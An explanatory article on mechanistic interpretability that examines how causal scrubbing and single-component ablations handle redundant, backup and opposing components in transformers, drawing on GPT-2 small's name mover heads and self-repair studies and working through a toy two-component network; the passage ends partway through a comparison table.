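# Causal Scrubbing and Redundant Components: What Whole-Hypothesis Resampling Tests Can and Cannot Detect

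## Why removing one component at a time misses backups

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers typically explain a behaviour by identifying a few parts that carry it and treating the rest as irrelevant. To test an explanation, they disable a part or replace its output with something uninformative, then measure how much of the behaviour remains. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement the explanation allows in a single run. The older, simpler method of disabling one part at a time gives misleading results wherever a network contains redundant parts, and language models contain many.

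### Components, circuits and ablation

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the computation. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones ("attends" to them) and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. An MLP layer processes each position separately. A component is any unit whose output an experimenter can replace, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

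The final state of the residual stream is the sum of the original input and every component's output. The model turns that sum into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One way to judge a component's importance is by its direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token with everything else held fixed. Components can also matter indirectly, by supplying intermediate results to later ones. A circuit is the set of components, together with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

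Another way to judge a component's importance is ablation, which removes the component's output to see how the final answer changes. Three versions are common. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset. Perhaps for this reason, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only what varies across that set. Resampling ablation, the version that causal scrubbing uses, substitutes the component's output on another input from the dataset. The network does produce this value, though in a different context. The value differs from draw to draw, so the experimenter has to average over many draws.

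### The name movers of GPT-2 small

The standard example of redundancy comes from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Wang and colleagues tried to explain how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They mainly measured the logit margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

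The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Heads in the early and middle layers detect the repetition of "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from that name. The circuit ends with three name mover heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, which attend from the last position back to "Mary" and add that name to the output.

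Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by their direct effect on the logits. For each head, they replaced only the part of the output that reaches the logits without passing through another head, using its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for large drops in the margin. They also found two heads for which this replacement raised the margin. These negative name movers attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. It is unclear why a model would learn this, but the researchers speculate that it hedges the prediction and so avoids a large penalty in training when the answer is wrong.

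To check whether they had overlooked any copies, they then mean-ablated all three name movers at once. Based on the name movers' direct effects, this should have destroyed the behaviour, but the margin fell by only 5%.

After ablating the name movers, the researchers searched again and found other heads supplying the missing name. They selected eight with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers even in the intact model, while the other four attend partly or mainly to the wrong name. The negative name movers also became less negative after the ablation, and one even began to favour the correct name.

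Four years on, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again, with zero ablation and a different set of prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. In terms of odds, "Mary" went from about thirteen times as probable as "John" to about ten times. The direct contributions behind that modest change moved a great deal more:

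| Contribution to the logit margin | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute a little. The backups' contribution roughly triples. Gong and colleagues credit these eight heads with the compensation, but by their figures the remaining heads shifted by just as much. The remaining heads include the two negative name movers, so part of what looks like heads growing stronger is probably weaker opposition from these two.

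The drop is about 11% here, against 5% in the original study. The prompts and the type of ablation both differ, so neither percentage should be treated as a fixed property of the model. The qualitative result is the same in both studies, and a joint ablation confirms it. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

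Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find the backups. If one ranks the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much ablating each one alone changes the output, none of the eight backups appears in the top twenty. An analyst who relied on that ranking would dismiss them as irrelevant.

### Backups, duplicates and opposing components

The IOI heads show two kinds of relation between components that can distort ablation results, and there is a third, simpler kind.

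A primary component carries the behaviour in the intact network, while a backup component contributes little there and more when a primary is disturbed. Ablating one component at a time underestimates the importance of both. When the primary is removed, the backup compensates, so the measured loss is smaller than the primary's contribution. Removing the backup has little effect because the primary is still there.

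A duplicate component always does the same work as another, in parallel with it. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits whose results the model combines with a logical OR, so that either is sufficient. Removing one leaves the answer intact, so each looks dispensable even though the model needs at least one of them. Single ablation underestimates duplicates only where a later step saturates, meaning that one copy is already enough. If two duplicates simply add half the margin each, removing one halves the margin and its contribution is visible. Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that training would favour perfectly redundant parts, but they regard redundancy as more likely when one examines a narrow task, because two components that differ in general may do the same thing on that task.

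An opposing component is one whose output works against the behaviour in the intact network, as the negative name movers do. Removing it improves performance, so single ablation does detect it. However, single ablation can understate the effect of the component it opposes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7*x*, leaving a net contribution of 0.3*x*. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, although the early component's direct effect was *x*. This happens because the later component depends on the early one. If a third component drives both independently, the subtraction continues after the ablation and the logit falls by the full *x*.

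The table compares the three patterns for an idealised pair of components, A and B. The numbers are hypothetical and show the strength of the behaviour in each condition.

| Pattern | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the primary, B its backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B are duplicates, either sufficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A supports the behaviour, B cancels 70% of A | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

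The rows for backups and duplicates are identical, so no combination of removals, single or joint, can tell a perfect backup from a perfect duplicate. Telling them apart requires looking at B's output in the undisturbed network, where A is intact and B is active only if it is a duplicate.

Real components do not fit neatly into these rows. The eight backups in GPT-2 small already do some of what the name movers do in the intact model, where they contribute +0.57 to the margin. One of them, the seventh head of the eleventh layer, adds +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 after the ablation. It attends strongly to "Mary" even in the intact model, so it is something of a weak duplicate as well as a backup. "Backup" describes a head's role on a given task, not a fixed type of head. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text the so-called backups sometimes move names without any ablation.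 They also fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names.

Opposition may be much more common than two odd heads in a small model suggest. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions is around −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite directions. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it does not account for the negative name movers. It also occurs in ordinary runs without ablation, which distinguishes it from compensation for damage. But Patrawala and colleagues found by intervention that the later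 layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the earlier contribution, and Rushing and Nanda's example depends on this kind of causal link.

### How general self-repair is

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a behaviour after an ablation because later computation changes in response. When Wang and colleagues found it in 2022, they suspected it was a by-product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing. They left open whether anything similar happened beyond the specific case they studied. Much of the general measurement of self-repair comes from two studies in the following years.

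McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player plays professionally. For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its values on fifteen other prompts (resampling ablation) and measured the total change. For most prompts and layers, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of an input.

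McGrath and colleagues traced the difference layer by layer and found two sources. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which is the Hydra effect of the paper's title. Late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP response accounted for more of the recovery towards the later layers, and for nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32. On average, compensation was smaller than the loss, so ablation still had a measurable effect. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

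Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts cover a narrow range of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore resampled single heads on general text from The Pile (a large training corpus) in Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

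By this measure, many heads in the later layers of all these models show self-repair. The repair is incomplete on average and, above all, noisy. The same head may undergo almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the model does better without the head. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect has no clear relation to how much ablating the head harms the model's performance. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any single mechanism or simple rule will explain self-repair.

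One contribution turned out to have nothing to do with backups. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's overall size, a step named LayerNorm. Taking away a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Writing *S* and *S′* for the factor before and after the ablation, the change in the logit (for a head in the last layer, with no other components after it) is

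(*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in the head's direct effect.

Even a ratio of 1.02 has a noticeable effect, because a token that leads another by 10 logits gains a further 0.2. On the tokens where a head matters most, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda advise treating this figure as only an indication, because they had to cap extreme values to obtain it. For one head of the smallest Pythia model they tested, the factor shrank on 91% of such tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Some self-repair is therefore an artefact of the ablation itself, and zero ablation produces the most.

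Another mechanism is the disappearing subtraction described above. Rushing and Nanda traced it to small numbers of MLP neurons, which mostly differed from prompt to prompt. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

These results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models of at most seven billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for today's much larger systems. In these models, repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablating components one at a time still finds most of the important ones. Rushing and Nanda expected the errors to fall on borderline cases, but they warned that repair can be complete on narrow distributions. The three name movers come close to such a case.

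All of these experiments remove a single head, a single layer or a small group of heads from an otherwise intact network, so any component that could compensate is still in place. But an explanation of which components matter also implies that all the others do not. An experimenter can test this by replacing all the supposedly irrelevant components at the same time, including any unnoticed backups. Does testing a whole hypothesis at once avoid the problem?

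## How causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis

Researchers usually choose ablations case by case, to suit the explanation they have in mind. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a single procedure that derives the ablations from the explanation itself. The experimenter first writes the explanation as a formal hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, certain activations (the values that components output on a particular input) can be replaced with activations from other inputs without harming the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as possible at once and measures how much the loss rises, where the loss is the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check whether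 a circuit causes a behaviour.

### The three parts of a hypothesis

The experimenter tries to explain an average, typically a model's average loss over a chosen dataset of inputs and their correct labels. A hypothesis about that average has three parts.

The first part is a computational graph of the model, in which nodes stand for calculations and arrows show where each result is used. A node that feeds another is its parent, and the final node computes the loss. The graph must give the same result as the model on every input in the dataset, but experimenters choose how finely to divide it. They can split one head's output into several terms or merge most of the network into a single node. In one test on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research used only five nodes.

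The second part, the interpretation, is a simpler graph whose nodes compute features a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.

The third part is a map from the interpretation into the model's graph. It assigns each node of the interpretation its own node in the model, and wherever the interpretation has an arrow, the model must have one between the corresponding nodes. The map need not cover the whole model, and any node or connection it leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis. A component can therefore be important to one later component and unimportant to another.

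The map pairs an activation with a feature but doesn't specify how the activation encodes it. The test therefore checks only whether activations are interchangeable between inputs that share the feature's value. This still goes further than ordinary ablation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that ablations are generally suited to finding which components matter, but not what information each one processes.

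### One scrubbed run, step by step

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small model that receives three numbers, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. Components A, B and C each read the numbers, D combines their outputs, and the final node computes the loss from D and the correct label, which is true or false. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether *z*₁ is greater than 3, B represents whether *z*₂ is greater than 3, and D represents whether at least one of these is true (a logical OR). Also under the hypothesis, C is unimportant, as are the connections that carry *z*₂ and *z*₃ into A and *z*₁ and *z*₃ into B.

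The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true". A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. D's can too, because the OR is true for both inputs. B's cannot, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. It draws a reference input at random, then does the following for the parents of each important node:

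- For an important parent, it draws a new input that agrees with the current reference input on the parent's claimed feature. The new input becomes the reference for that parent, and the algorithm repeats the procedure there.
- For the unimportant parents, it draws one random input, runs the model on it in the normal way and copies their activations from that run. All the unimportant parents of a node share this draw by default, though an experimenter can also write the hypothesis so that they have separate draws.

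Once the algorithm has values for all of a node's parents, it computes the node from them. The table shows one run of the example. The first two inputs are Redwood Research's, and the others are invented for illustration.

| What the algorithm replaces | What the new input must share | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (reference input) | – | (5, 6, 7), label true |
| D | With (5, 6, 7): the OR is true | (8, 0, 4) |
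| A | With (8, 0, 4): *z*₁ is greater than 3 | (4, 1, 9) |
| B | With (8, 0, 4): *z*₂ is not greater than 3 | (7, 2, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 2, 6) |
| *z*₂ and *z*₃ on their way into A | Nothing | (2, 9, 3) |
| *z*₁ and *z*₃ on their way into B | Nothing | (6, 5, 8) |

A's input combines the 4 from its reference input with the other two numbers from a random input, so the model computes A on (4, 9, 3). It computes B on (6, 2, 8), an input built the same way. C's activation comes from an ordinary run on (1, 2, 6). D combines the three activations, and the final node compares D's output with the original label, "true".

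If the hypothesis is right, A signals "yes", B signals "no" and D still gives the correct answer. On the original input, B would also have signalled "yes". The algorithm can change this because D's claimed feature is only the OR of the two checks, so which one succeeded should make no difference. The experimenter repeats the procedure with many reference inputs and fresh draws, then averages the loss. If C does carry something that D depends on, its activation will often bring the wrong information and the average loss will rise.

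Although these runs mix many inputs, *Causal scrubbing* proves in its appendix that each drawn input, taken by itself, has the same distribution as the dataset. This is because replacing a randomly chosen input with a random member of the group that shares its feature value leaves every input as likely as before. The features that enter each step of the interpretation also keep their usual combinations, so D receives "yes" from A and "no" from B as often as it would in normal operation. Subject to that constraint, the inputs are as random as possible. The procedure therefore breaks every relation between activations that the hypothesis leaves out and preserves those it includes.

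### A separate copy of the input for every path

In the example, A, B and C worked from different inputs, but in a normal run they would share one. To allow this, Redwood Research redraws the model as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input, so a replacement on one path doesn't affect the others.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, write this out for a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to what came before, as in a transformer's residual stream:

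*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* occurs four times, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own name produces the expanded version:

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

If all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. To test the claim that *f*₁ makes no use of *f*₀'s output, the experimenter changes only *x*₃. Within the same run, *f*₀ then has its normal value on the direct path to the output and a value from a different input on the path through *f*₁. An ordinary ablation of *f*₀ would replace its value on both paths.

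Each additional layer doubles the number of paths through a model, because a path can either pass through the layer or skip it. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, which makes about 17 million paths even ignoring separate heads and token positions. Causal scrubbing doesn't have to build the whole tree of paths, because the recursion follows only the important ones and an unimportant node needs just one ordinary run. But a member of the team confirmed in the discussion below the post that, in the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. The most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis checker combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. One attention head accounted for 42 of them, one for each position in the sequence.

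Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching, a special case that takes less compute. It tests only which paths matter, not which features they carry, so each run needs just two inputs, one for all the important paths and one for all the unimportant ones.

### Which components can react to the replacements

Whether a component can take part in self-repair during a scrubbed run depends on how the hypothesis classifies it.

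Suppose *f*₀ in the two-layer network is a primary component and *f*₁ is its backup. If an experimenter resamples only *f*₀, using a random input *x′*, the model computes *f*₁(*f*₀(*x′*) + *x*). The backup can then respond to the mismatch between the primary's resampled value and the rest of the residual stream.

Under a hypothesis that includes *f*₀ and leaves out *f*₁, causal scrubbing instead uses *f*₁(*f*₀(*x′*) + *x′*). This is the backup's activation from an undisturbed run on another input, *x′*, in which the primary was working normally. Replacements elsewhere in the scrubbed run cannot affect this activation, so the backup cannot compensate as it can in a single ablation.

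If the hypothesis does include *f*₁, the algorithm recomputes it from the values the recursion supplies, so its output can change with them. But only values in its own branch of the tree can affect it. The copy of the primary that feeds the backup is separate from the copy that goes directly to the output, so even an important backup does not change when only the direct copy is replaced.

This insulation of unimportant components depends on a detail that not every description of causal scrubbing shares. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) restate the method in *Causal Abstraction* as part of a general theory of interpretability experiments. They point out that an ordinary circuit test intervenes only on connections outside the circuit, whereas causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network. Connections outside the circuit take values from random inputs, and those inside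 take values from inputs that agree on the relevant feature.

In the algorithm that Geiger and colleagues print, however, each unimportant connection gets its own random input, and the recursion continues upstream of it. An unimportant component's activation is then computed from parents that each had a different input, instead of coming from one coherent run, and a backup might react to the mismatch. The table shows what *f*₁ computes in each case, with *x′* and *x″* as separate random inputs. For simplicity, it leaves out swaps between inputs that share a feature, so important connections carry the original input *x*.

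| Procedure | What *f*₁ computes | Can *f*₁ react to a mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of *f*₀ alone | *f*₁(*f*₀(*x′*) + *x*) | Yes |
| Redwood Research's algorithm, *f*₁ unimportant | *f*₁(*f*₀(*x′*) + *x′*) | No, there is none |
| Redwood Research's algorithm, *f*₁ important but its connection from *f*₀ unimportant | *f*₁(*f*₀(*x′*) + *x*) | Yes |
| Geiger and colleagues' version, *f*₁ unimportant | *f*₁(*f*₀(*x′*) + *x″*) | Yes |

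Geiger and colleagues also observe that causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to select inputs. The experimenter never changes a feature in the interpretation to predict how the model's output should change. None of the replacements should make a difference.

### Why the replacement comes from another input

Redwood Research propose that saying a component does not matter should mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the behaviour. This is weaker than saying that the model makes no use of the component's output. The model may still rely on the activations' usual range or average, so replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck it in practice. Replacing them with activations from another randomly chosen input keeps those general properties and breaks only the link with the present input.

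Zero and mean ablation instead test whether a slightly different model, with the component in effect deleted, would do equally well. For example, zero ablation removes a name mover head's output, while resampling makes the head promote a name from another sentence, which may push the model toward a wrong answer.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives several reasons to distrust the older methods. The mean of many plausible activations may be a value that the model never produces, so its effect is hard to predict. Suppose a component carries no relevant information, but its mean value pushes the model's numerical estimates upwards. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the estimates are too high even without ablation, and harmful where they are too low.

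Another reason to use resampling instead of zero ablation is redundancy. The researchers imagine a model trained with dropout that normally relies on modules M1 and M2. If M2 is missing, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Zero-ablating M2 triggers this switch, so M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling M2 supplies a normal-looking but wrong output, so M3 does not take over and performance drops.

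The researchers concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic. It works only if the backup responds to a missing signal but not to a wrong one. Real backups are less selective, because the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured occurred under resampling. Resampling may avoid some self-repair, but the protection described above for components that the hypothesis leaves out comes from taking their activations from an undisturbed run.

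Causal scrubbing is also a demanding standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which makes their circuits unusually easy to isolate. Even these circuits were not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. In early results, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was by itself much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The researchers used mean ablation instead and argued that the loss in faithfulness was "not so bad".

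### The loss-recovered score

To summarise the result, Redwood Research place the scrubbed model's average loss on a scale between two reference values:

loss recovered = (shuffled-label loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled-label loss − original loss)

The original model scores 100%. A score of 0% corresponds to the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs, which is the loss one would expect if those outputs were unrelated to the inputs. With hypothetical losses of 2.0 for shuffled labels, 0.4 for the original model and 0.8 for the scrubbed model, the score is (2.0 − 0.8) / (2.0 − 0.4) = 75%. The score can be negative, and it exceeds 100% if the scrubbed model does better than the original.

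For the parenthesis checker, the researchers tested claims about three attention heads. They hypothesized that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that the third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. A hypothesis that specified how the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of the loss. The figure was 84% when the hypothesis specified this only for the third head, and 72% when it did so for all three. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so there are more ways for them to fail.

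The researchers also studied induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it continued before, in a two-layer language model. A simple hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss, but adding further paths and details to it raised the figure to 86%.

These percentages are measured against the loss on shuffled labels, so they are not shares of the behaviour explained. Shuffled labels are a harsh baseline because a confident model has a high loss on each error. The parenthesis checker's original loss was 0.0003, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 99.97%. If it is equally confident on every input and the two labels are equally common, its shuffled-label loss is roughly 4.05. A model that gave both answers a probability of 50% would then have a loss of 0.69 and score 83%, while one that kept its full confidence but gave the wrong answer on 14% of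 inputs would score 72%.

Redwood Research chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses, and a model that makes no real guesses does not explain them. In the appendix, they call the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treat it as an aid for comparing losses. Some months later, one of the developers wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

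The score also compares average losses rather than individual outputs. The researchers preferred this because matching every output would require explaining the model's random noise as well. However, averaging can let gains in one place hide damage in another, and this problem becomes acute when components compensate for or oppose each other.

### What the dataset leaves untested

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that divide the dataset's inputs into the same groups, because they permit the same swaps and so receive the same score. In the IOI sentences, for instance, the name that occurs only once is always the indirect object. The hypothesis that a head represents "the name that occurs once" would therefore score the same as the hypothesis that it represents "the person who receives the drink", although the two describe different computations. If two features are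 highly correlated but not identical, choosing the wrong one will barely affect the score.

The algorithm is also limited to swapping in inputs from the dataset. Redwood Research give the example of a feature that depends on a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a particular last name at three other positions. Probably only one text on the web fits that description, so the algorithm would replace the activation with itself and the claim would pass without being tested. The original algorithm also requires exact agreement, so when a quantity is continuous, it cannot swap inputs whose values are only close.

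Under the most extreme hypothesis, every component is important and represents the entire input. If no two inputs in the dataset are identical, causal scrubbing can replace each activation only with itself, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss but explains nothing. How informative a high score is therefore depends on which replacements the hypothesis allows.

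## What the test does with a backup component

Causal scrubbing recomputes only the components that a hypothesis includes, so a backup's response depends on how the hypothesis classifies it. A hypothetical network with two components illustrates this.

### A primary and a backup

The network receives a label *s*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has to output the same value. The primary, P, copies the input. The backup, B, reads both the input and P and outputs the difference between them. The network adds the two:

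P = *s*,  B = *s* − P,  output = P + B

The loss is the squared error, (output − *s*)². In the intact network, P is always right, so B outputs zero on both inputs and the loss is 0. With shuffled labels, the output is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so the average loss is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A scrubbed run with an average loss of 2 therefore scores 0%, and one with a loss of 0 scores 100%.

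Suppose an experimenter replaces P's output with some value *p* and lets B respond. B becomes *s* − *p*, so the output is *p* + (*s* − *p*) = *s*, and the loss stays at 0 whatever *p* is. Zero ablation sets *p* to 0, and so does mean ablation, because +1 and −1 average to 0. B then outputs *s* on its own. Resampling sets *p* to the label of a random input. When that label is wrong, B outputs 2*s*, which cancels the wrong value and adds the right one.

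Ablating B alone costs nothing either. B outputs zero on every input, so its zero, mean and resampled values are all the same.

Anyone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The IOI name movers and their backups show a milder form of this effect. Ablating P and B together shows that the network needs at least one of them. Zero-ablating both gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1, and resampling both gives another input's label and a loss of 2.

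### Five hypotheses about the same network

Causal scrubbing can test several explanations of this network. With the default draws, *s*′ in the table is the label drawn for the output's unimportant parents, and *s*″ is the label drawn for B's unimportant parents.

| Hypothesis | P's value at the output | B's value | Output | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | *s*′ | 0 | *s*′ | 2 | 0% |
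| Only P | *s* | 0 | *s* | 0 | 100% |
| Only B, reading the input | *s*′ | *s* − *s*″ | *s* + *s*′ − *s*″ | 2 | 0% |
| P and B, with the connection from P to B | *s* | 0 | *s* | 0 | 100% |
| P and B, without that connection | *s* | *s* − *s*″ | 2*s* − *s*″ | 2 | 0% |

The hypothesis that neither component matters, which single ablations suggest, scores 0%. Both components take their values from an ordinary run on another input. P contributes that input's label and B contributes zero, so the output has no relation to the correct answer. B can't compensate because its value comes from a run in which P was working. Testing a whole hypothesis has a clear advantage here, because a researcher can't dismiss an entire redundant set without losing the behaviour.

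"Only P" scores 100% even though it leaves out the backup, B. B's value is zero on both the original input and the other input, so replacing one with the other changes nothing.

The hypothesis "Only B, reading the input" fails because the output receives *s*′ from P, while B receives *s*″ in P's place and compensates for that instead. If both came from the same draw, B's correction would cancel the error from P and this false hypothesis would pass.

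The fourth hypothesis describes the network completely. On B's branch of the tree, the input and P carry the same label, so B computes zero and the output is right. This hypothesis scores the same as "Only P", so the score gives a researcher no reason to prefer the complete description to the partial one.

The last hypothesis treats B as a second source of the answer that depends only on the input. This is false because B also depends on P, and the algorithm detects the mistake. It resamples the copy of P that feeds into B, and half the time this copy has the wrong label. B then outputs 2*s* to correct an error that exists only on its own branch. P is still right on the direct path, so the final output is 3*s* and the squared error is 4.

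The test correctly rejects this hypothesis, but its score could easily mislead a researcher who used it as a guide. Redwood Research recommend making hypotheses gradually more specific while monitoring how well they explain the behaviour. A researcher who started with "Only P" and added B without its link to P would see the score fall from 100% to 0%. Deleting B would restore the perfect score, so the researcher would naturally conclude that B does not belong in the explanation. Adding the missing link would also restore the perfect score, but the score does not indicate that this is the repair to make.

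The size of the penalty depends on the loss. Under the last hypothesis the output is either *s* or 3*s*, so its sign is always correct, and a test that counted only correct signs would show no damage. Language models are usually judged by the probability they give the correct token. If a backup became active in this way and added to that token's logit, it could lower the loss, which might improve the incomplete hypothesis's score.

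Real backups are also imperfect. Suppose B makes up only 70% of what P fails to supply, so that B = 0.7(*s* − P), in line with the strongest repair that McGrath and colleagues measured. Resampling P alone now raises the loss to 0.18, a score of 91%. "P and B, without that connection" scores 51%. "Only P" still scores 100%, because a backup of any strength outputs zero while P is intact.

That perfect score depends on taking B's activation from one coherent run. Geiger and colleagues' version uses separate draws, so B would receive one label from the input and another from P, and would output *s*′ − *s*″ instead of zero. The average loss would be 2, so "Only P" would score 0%. The same explanation of the same network therefore gets opposite results under two published descriptions of causal scrubbing.

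### Whether leaving out the backup is an error

There is a good case that "Only P" deserves its score. B's output is constant on this dataset, so it carries no information and is irrelevant in Redwood Research's sense. If we replaced B with a component that always outputs zero, the network would still give the same answer on every input for the same reason, so it would be odd if the explanation had to change.

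The same researchers analyse a related example, a small model in which one neuron stores two features at once, so that each interferes with the other. They write that if the model were actively compensating for the interference, the explanation would have to describe this to capture the true loss. But such compensation would operate on ordinary inputs. B has nothing to correct on those inputs, so an account of the loss can leave it out.

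The case against "Only P" is that people want explanations to account for more than the average loss. Someone who believes that P alone carries the behaviour will expect resampling P to destroy it, with a loss of 2, but the actual loss is 0. An engineer who tried to switch the behaviour off by removing P would fail, and "Only P" would not explain why. Omitting B could matter even without an intervention. On an unusual input where P made a mistake but B still read the label correctly, B would correct the output, but someone relying on "Only P" would expect an error.

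Rushing and Nanda find the same difficulty with primary components. They ask whether a component is irrelevant or important if it has a large direct effect but the network fully compensates for its removal. They don't think the "true effect" of such a component is clear.

Separating two claims resolves much of this disagreement. Causal scrubbing supports the true claim that P's output accounts for the low loss on this dataset. It does not test whether the behaviour would survive without P. The behaviour would survive, so it is false to say that it depends on P in that sense. Treating a high score as evidence of such dependence is a mistake, though a harmless one for a researcher who only wants to know how the network normally gets its answers. It is not harmless for a researcher who plans to edit the network.

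A better choice of random inputs could not fix this for "Only P" either. The scrubbed run uses B's values from undisturbed runs, and these are zero whether B is a backup or a component that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that scores computed for each component from the intact model can fail to tell a backup from an inert component. The last hypothesis in the table does distinguish them, since it would score 100% if B were inert, but a researcher would have to suspect B already to use it.

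Trained networks are a little easier in this respect. The eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small contribute to the margin even in the intact model, so an explanation that left them out would probably lose some of its score. That loss would reflect only what the backups normally contribute, not how much they could contribute.

### Missing signals and wrong signals

Resampling P in the two-component network does not reveal P's importance. This seems to conflict with Redwood Research's dropout example, where resampling reveals a module's importance that zero ablation misses.

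The difference arises because B corrects any error in P, whereas the backup in that example, M3, responds only to a missing signal. A version of B that works like M3 would act as a switch, outputting *s* if P is exactly 0 and zero otherwise. The table gives the average loss for both kinds of backup, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the shuffled-label loss.

| Test | B corrects any error | B responds only if P is missing |
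|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation of P alone | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling ablation of P alone | 0 | 2 |
| Scrubbing "Neither matters" | 2 | 2 |
| Scrubbing "Only P" | 0 | 0 |
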